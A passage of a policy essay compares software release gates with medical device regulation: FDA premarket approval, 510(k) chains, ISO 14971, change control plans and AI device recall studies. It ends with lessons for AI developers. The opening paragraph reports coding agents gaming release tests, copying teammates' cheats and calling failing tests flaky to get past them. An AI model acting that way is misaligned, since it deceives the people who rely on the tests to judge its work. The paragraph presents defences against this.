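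A model that writes better code may also be better at finding such shortcuts, so a team that switches models should check whether its tests still measure the same thing.

Cheating could also spread among agents that work in a team. An agent may copy a teammate's cheat after seeing it accepted, or even after seeing the gate reject it. This would be a serious problem for a release gate because it can only reject code. It might keep one cheat out of the product while other agents that saw the attempt go on to try the same thing. A company can reduce the risk by hiding failed attempts from other agents and running the final tests where no agent can read or change them. It should also let only people rerun, skip or quarantine tests, since an agent with that power could get past a failing test by calling it flaky.

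## Release gates in medical device regulation

Software companies write and run most of their own release gates, but a company that makes pacemakers, or software that reads X-rays, usually needs an outside body's permission before it can sell them. In the United States that body is the FDA. Its final decision on a high-risk device is compensatory, because a large health benefit can justify a serious risk. But the maker must also meet some requirements that no benefit can offset.

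### Two routes to the American market

The FDA puts devices into three classes by risk. Class III, the highest, includes pacemakers and artificial heart valves, and most devices in this class need *premarket approval*. The maker has to provide reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective, usually with clinical trials. The FDA then weighs the probable benefit to patients' health against the probable risk of injury or illness.

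In its guidance on benefit and risk, the FDA tells reviewers to consider how large, likely and lasting the benefits are, how severe and common the harms are, and how uncertain the evidence is. Reviewers also consider what other treatments exist and how much risk patients would accept. Suppose a new heart valve causes a stroke in 3% of patients. The FDA might approve it for people who are too frail for surgery and would probably die without it, but reject it for healthier people who could have a safer operation.

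The lives the valve might save cannot, however, make up for poor manufacturing. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which covers updates to AI-enabled devices, notes that the agency must refuse premarket approval if it finds that the maker's production methods or facilities break FDA quality rules.

Most devices that need FDA review take an easier route, called *510(k) clearance* after a section of the law. The maker must show that its device is *substantially equivalent* to a *predicate*, a device already legally on the market. Both must have the same intended use. If their technology differs, the maker must also show that the difference raises no new kind of safety question and that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. The maker usually doesn't need to run a clinical trial.

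A new intended use rules out 510(k) clearance, however well the device performs. The safety comparison is more flexible, since FDA guidance allows a device with new technology to carry somewhat more risk than its predicate if it also brings more benefit. The quality rules are also looser, because the FDA can withhold clearance over poor manufacturing only if the fault is substantially likely to seriously endanger people's health. A low- or moderate-risk device with no suitable predicate can use a third route, De Novo, in which the maker must demonstrate safety and effectiveness directly.

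*How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform*, a review of American and European rules, cites government figures for 2003 to 2007. The FDA cleared 90% of 13,199 510(k) submissions for devices in the two lower classes and approved 78% of 217 original applications for premarket approval. As with change advisory boards, a high approval rate doesn't show that the gate is weak.

### Reducing a risk before weighing it

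ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, tells makers to work in a fixed order:

1. Decide what level of risk is acceptable.
2. Identify each hazard, and estimate how likely it is to cause harm and how severe the harm would be.
3. Reduce unacceptable risks, first by changing the design, then by adding protection such as alarms, and only then by warning users.
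4. Check the risk that remains. If it is still too high and no further reduction is practicable, compare it with the device's benefits.
5. Weigh all the remaining risks together against the benefits.

A benefit can offset an unacceptable risk, but only after the maker has taken every practicable step to reduce it. Suppose a drug pump gives a fatal overdose when a nurse types 50 instead of 5. The maker can't defend the pump by pointing to its accuracy if a simple limit on the dose would prevent the error. If the benefits don't outweigh the remaining risk, the maker has to change the device, narrow its intended use or abandon it. The standard defines benefits in terms of health and patient care, so higher sales don't count as a benefit.

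The EU's Medical Device Regulation requires makers to reduce risks as far as possible "without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio". For example, lowering the radiation dose of an X-ray machine makes it safer, but too low a dose leaves the picture too blurred to show a fracture. The maker must lower the dose until any further reduction would lose more in clarity than it gained in safety, and should then stop. This avoids the main fault of a lexicographic rule, under which even the smallest gain in safety would justify a useless picture.

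The remaining risks must also be acceptable when weighed against the benefits. For all but the lowest-risk devices, an independent organisation called a *notified body* checks the evidence and must issue a certificate before the maker can sell the device.

| Requirement | Can a good result elsewhere offset a failure? |
|---|---|
| US premarket approval: benefit and risk | Yes, if the benefit to patients outweighs the risk |
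| US premarket approval: manufacturing quality | No |
| 510(k): same intended use as the predicate | No |
| 510(k): as safe and effective as the predicate | Partly, since more benefit can justify somewhat more risk |
| ISO 14971: each risk at an acceptable level | Yes, but only when no further reduction is practicable |
| EU: each risk reduced as far as possible | No, but the duty ends where further reduction would do more harm than good |
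| EU: remaining risks acceptable | Yes, if the benefits outweigh them |

### Planning an update before building it

A maker normally needs a new submission for any change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is awkward for software that improves as its maker collects more data. As the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains, Congress therefore lets makers get certain changes authorized in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. The FDA published its final guidance on these plans for AI in December 2024. The August 2025 version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, keeps the same three-part plan, which covers the changes, the methods, and the benefits and risks.

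The process works like this:

1. The maker lists a small number of specific changes that it intends to make.
2. For each change, it states what data it will use, how it will retrain the model, how it will test the result, and what result it requires.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change alone and of all the changes together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan with the device and authorizes both.
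5. The maker builds the new version and runs the planned tests.
6. If the version passes, the maker can release it without asking the FDA again. If it fails, the maker records the failure and doesn't release the change.
7. The maker tells users what has changed and monitors how the new version performs.

One of the FDA's hypothetical devices reads chest X-rays of hospital patients and looks for misplaced feeding tubes. It moves suspicious X-rays up the radiologist's queue. The maker wants to retrain the model so that it detects more misplaced tubes. The guidance leaves the figures blank, so suppose the original device detects 85% of misplaced tubes and gives a false alarm on 10% of correctly placed ones. The plan requires the 95% confidence interval for detection to lie entirely above 85%, and the interval for false alarms to lie entirely below 12%. The maker sets aside 400 X-rays with misplaced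 tubes and 1,000 with correctly placed ones for each test:

| Version | Misplaced tubes detected | False alarms | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| First retrained model | 91% (88.2% to 93.8%) | 13% (10.9% to 15.1%) | Not released |
| Second retrained model | 90% (87.1% to 92.9%) | 9.5% (7.7% to 11.3%) | Released |

The first model detects slightly more misplaced tubes, but this can't make up for its false alarms. The maker also wants the device to work with more X-ray machines, and has to show that its performance on the new machines is statistically equivalent to that on the old ones. If the maker then finds that it can train the model on the same images to detect a collapsed lung just as accurately, it still can't add that feature under the plan, because the FDA never reviewed it. The maker has to make a new submission.

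### How the plan protects the test

The FDA's guidance addresses several ways a release test can lose its value. Developers should have no access to the test data while they build the model, and the FDA asks makers who plan to reuse a test set how they will avoid learning from earlier results. In the feeding tube example, the maker should therefore test the second model on new X-rays.

A maker may repeat a failed test only if it investigates the failure and finds a cause unrelated to the plan. A damaged image file might qualify. This is much stricter than rerunning a flaky software test until it passes, but the maker does the investigating and has an obvious interest in finding such a cause.

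Makers should also compare each new version with both the original device and the last modified version, which guards against both problems in Feng and colleagues' simulations. In another of the FDA's examples, a hospital monitor warns staff when a patient becomes unstable. The maker may let the monitor detect a slightly smaller share of emergencies in return for fewer false alarms, but it measures the permitted loss from the original device, which prevents biocreep while the plan is in force.

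The FDA's example of software that highlights possible cancers during imaging is the closest match to a gate that doesn't let capability gains offset safety failures. The maker wants to speed up the software, but it can release a faster version only if sensitivity and specificity stay above the levels set in the plan, however large the gain in speed.

Companies also can't change the test without going back to the FDA. In an example about ventilator software, the FDA has already authorized a change to the software, but the maker can't use the planned method for establishing the right answers and substitutes another. The maker then needs a new submission because it didn't test the change as planned. Under a similar rule, xAI would have needed outside permission before replacing its original honesty test with a modified one. A maker that ignores its plan risks having its product legally classed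 as "adulterated" and "misbranded", and the FDA can seek to seize the product or stop its sale.

A change that fails the preset criteria can still reach patients if the maker submits it to the FDA and persuades the agency that its benefits justify its risks. This works like a waiver that only the FDA can grant. It seems a good compromise because the criteria bind the maker, which has the strongest interest in release, but the FDA can still correct a criterion that turns out to be bad.

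*Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI enabled devices*, from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reports that most makers of AI-enabled devices were not using predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) between 2023 and 2025. The researchers called this a missed opportunity to improve the devices. One reason may be that the final guidance came out only near the end of 2024. The guidance is also only a recommendation, so makers can propose another approach that satisfies the law. Other countries may adopt similar plans, since RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs* reports that an international forum of regulators has agreed on principles for them.

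### Chains of predicates

A 510(k) clearance depends on comparing a new device with an earlier one, called a predicate, which may itself have been cleared by comparison with an even older device. Small differences can add up until the newest device has little in common with the first. The law limits this for devices with change control plans by requiring a competitor to compare its product with the version that existed before any changes under the plan. But a modified version that gets its own clearance can then serve as a predicate.

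The University of Minnesota lists metal-on-metal hip replacements among the high-profile recalls that have raised concerns about the 510(k) route. In these implants a metal ball turns inside a metal cup, and wear can release particles that damage the surrounding tissue. DePuy brought one of them, the ASR XL, to the American market through 510(k) without a clinical trial. In a 2013 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg traced the ASR XL's ancestry through 95 devices and more than five decades. The ancestors included metal-on-metal hips that surgeons had stopped using because too many failed.

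DePuy recalled its ASR hips in 2010, after a British registry showed that about one in eight patients with the ASR XL had needed another operation within five years. By then surgeons had implanted about 93,000 ASR hips worldwide. The design had reached the market through a chain of paper comparisons with earlier devices, and those comparisons left out why it had previously been abandoned.

Metal-on-metal hips were Class III devices, so in principle they should have faced the stricter gate. But the law let high-risk device types sold before 1976 keep using 510(k) until the FDA required full applications, which it did for these hips only in 2016. Many other Class III devices also took this route. According to the review of American and European rules, the FDA considered 342 Class III submissions through 510(k) between 2003 and 2007 and cleared 228. As with the Delaney Clause, much of the harm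 came from gaps in what a strict rule covered.

Surgical mesh, used to repair hernias and support weak tissue, shows how little evidence can support the device at the start of a chain. *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes* examined the 11 meshes that each had more than 100 descendants. Two had been on sale before the present system began, so the FDA's website had no information about their safety. For six more, the public database lacked the required summary. The summaries for the last three mentioned laboratory tests without giving details, and none of the three presented clinical data. The oldest mesh, Mersilene Mesh, had 183 descendants. Makers may have had unpublished evidence, but outsiders could not check it.

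### Recalled predicates

American rules even allow a maker to use a recalled device as a predicate. *Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023), published in *JAMA*, examined 156 devices from the 510(k) route that had a Class I recall between 2017 and 2021. Class I recalls are the most serious kind, for faults with a high probability of causing serious harm or death. Of the 127 devices with identifiable predicates, 56 (44%) had relied on a predicate with a Class I recall of its own.

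Of the 156 devices, 104 had served as predicates for a total of 265 newer ones. Devices descended from recalled predicates were 6.4 times as likely to have a Class I recall themselves as those descended from matched predicates (95% confidence interval 3.6 to 11.4).

That is a large difference, and matching makes it harder to dismiss, but it doesn't prove that the choice of predicate caused the later recalls. Some designs are hard to make safe, and a manufacturer of such a device will naturally cite another of the same kind. A predicate may also have had a fault that its successor corrected. Still, an association this strong is a good reason for the FDA to accept the comparison only after the manufacturer shows that it has removed the earlier fault.

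The recall figures in *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* can't show whether premarket approval or 510(k) is the better gate. 510(k) devices accounted for 97% of the 5,362 recalls, but far more devices take that route. After nine years, the chance of a recall was 12.6% for a 510(k) device and 32.0% for one with premarket approval. For Class I recalls, it was 0.9% and 5.8%. But devices that need premarket approval are more dangerous to begin with, and doctors and regulators probably watch them more closely.

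A strict gate still leaves a lot of risk. Mooghali and colleagues followed 193 high-risk treatments that the FDA approved between 2014 and 2023. RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls* reports that they found no significant link between recalls and most of the features they could observe before approval.

*Risk of Recall Associated With Modifications to High-risk Medical Devices* found that each additional approved change to a device per year was associated with a 28% higher risk of recall. This may be partly because makers change devices more often when they already have problems.

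### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

By one count, the FDA has cleared 1,357 AI-enabled devices, 78% of them for radiology. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* argues that the 510(k) pathway lets gaps in evidence pass from one device to the next. Two studies have examined whether devices with weaker evidence are recalled more often.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database in November 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them (6.3%). A wrong diagnosis or measurement was the most common cause, accounting for 109 recalls. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the share for 510(k) devices in general.

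The researchers also sorted the devices by whether the FDA's public summary reported no clinical validation, a test on existing patient data, or a trial that followed new patients. After adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance, devices with no reported validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7). Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch sooner, but the study didn't test this. Publicly traded companies may also sell to more hospitals, which gives users more chances to find a fault.

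Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices up to August 2024, of which 43 had a recall:

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 2.6% |
| No | 218 | 7.8% |
| Information missing | 180 | 7.2% |

The raw recall rate was about three times as high without a study, but adjusting for other differences shrank the gap considerably. For a typical radiology device that combined software with hardware and had no reported safety problems, the estimated chance of recall within a year was 4.9% without a study (credible interval 1.6% to 16.8%) and 3.7% with one (1.2% to 12.7%). These intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals, overlap so much that the true difference could be zero.

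Part of the shrinkage may come from the method. Ren and colleagues used a statistical model that pulls weak effects towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalls. They also adjusted for problems that users reported after release. If poor testing leads to such problems, and the problems lead to recalls, this adjustment would hide some of the effect of poor testing. Whether a device included hardware made a much clearer difference, with recall rates of 12.1% for products that combined hardware and software and 2.1% for software alone.

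The two studies drew on much the same list of devices, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Together they make it likely that missing clinical evidence is a warning sign, but they do not show how many recalls a clinical study would prevent. Lee and colleagues propose clearances that expire unless the maker supplies confirming data. This would let useful devices reach patients early while returning the burden of proof to the maker. It would also expose more of the faults that appear only in use than a one-off gate would.

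### Which software counts as a device

A company can avoid all these gates if its product isn't legally a medical device. Since 2016, American law has exempted some software that helps doctors make decisions. To qualify, the software must work with medical information but not analyse medical images or signals. It must also support a health professional's decision and let that person review the basis for its recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. The X-ray reader is therefore still a device, but a program that matches a patient's records to treatment guidelines may be exempt.

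In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on the exemption. It had previously treated software that offered a doctor only one recommendation as a device. It now says it doesn't intend to enforce the device rules for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI as health care*, describes this as relaxed oversight for tools whose analysis and recommendations clinicians can review independently, and expects the FDA to simplify its rules further.

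The change removes an odd incentive for makers, who could previously escape regulation by adding a second, worse option to the list. But it also relies more on the doctor's review. A doctor with 20 patients waiting may accept a plausible recommendation without checking it, and the exemption only requires the software to make a review possible, even if nobody carries one out.

Generative AI makes the boundary harder to draw. In August 2026 the FDA (2026) asked for comments on how to assess the risks of medical devices that use generative AI and how to monitor those devices after release. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce responded in October on behalf of members that include device makers and AI developers. Its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supported the FDA's idea of judging risk by how independently a device acts and how much harm a wrong output could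 do. It also asked the FDA not to count software as a device if it falls outside the legal definition, and warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools.

The practical effect of that request, which on its face only restates the law, depends on who decides the doubtful cases. The Chamber's members would save money whenever the answer is "not a device", and AI companies face the same pressure when they classify their own models. Device makers also usually judge for themselves whether their software is a device, but the FDA writes the guidance on the boundary and can act against a product that it thinks a maker has misclassified. OpenAI, by contrast, wrote its own rule on autonomy and judged for itself whether GPT-5.3-Codex met it. The device boundary is likely to move again. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026)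 reports that the FDA plans to draft advice on generative AI and finalize broader guidance on AI-enabled devices within the following 12 months.

### What AI developers can borrow

AI companies could copy the change control plan more easily than any other part of device regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI released a ChatGPT model that had done worse than its predecessor in simulated conversations about self-harm, and outsiders couldn't tell whether its score was a pass. If OpenAI had filed a plan beforehand, it would have had to state the required result, and anyone with access to the plan could have checked whether the model met it.

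An outside authority would make such a plan much harder to rewrite. It wouldn't need to approve every update. It could review the plan once and then let the developer apply it, as the FDA does with device makers. This partly answers the objection that regulators are too slow for AI.

The order of steps in ISO 14971 would be useful even without a regulator. Under that standard, OpenAI would have had to use every practicable means of reducing the sycophancy in the March version of GPT-4o before citing the model's other strengths as a reason to keep it. Even then, better coding would not obviously count as a benefit to a person whose delusions the model encouraged. Device regulators mostly weigh benefits and risks for the same patients, who can often choose whether to accept the risks. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, most of the people at risk would have no say and get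 no benefit.

Mandatory reporting of harm also transfers well to AI. American device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury that their product may have caused, and they must report some malfunctions even if nobody was hurt. Researchers could link recalled predicates to later recalls only because regulators collect and publish such records. But the reports are incomplete. In Ren and colleagues' study, 22 of the 43 recalled devices had no matching report in either the American database or the notices from 18 European countries. An AI company would face a further problem, because a user harmed by bad advice may never connect the harm with the chatbot.

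Most devices have a narrow intended use, which general AI models lack. If a device checks feeding tube placement on X-rays, the tube is either in the right place or not, and the maker can collect X-rays from the kind of patients the device will serve. People use a general AI model to write code, plan holidays and talk about suicide, and no list of tests will cover all of that. Intended use also depends mainly on what the maker says its product is for. A chatbot can answer millions of medical questions without being a device, as long as its developer doesn't offer it for diagnosis or treatment.

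Device regulation also assumes that products change slowly. The FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker. By comparison, OpenAI's 27-day delay of GPT-6 Astra was unusual enough to make news. A change control plan speeds up only a few specific changes that the maker can describe in advance. A company that trains a new general model often doesn't know what the model will be able to do, so it can't promise that the model will stay within the old one's intended use.

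Such plans would work better for the smaller parts of an AI product. A company could write one for the classifier that detects conversations about self-harm. The plan would set the minimum share of real emergencies the classifier must detect and the maximum rate of false alarms, and it would require comparing each update with both the original and the latest version. The company could then update the classifier every week without debating again what counts as safe enough. A new model underneath the classifier would still need a full review.
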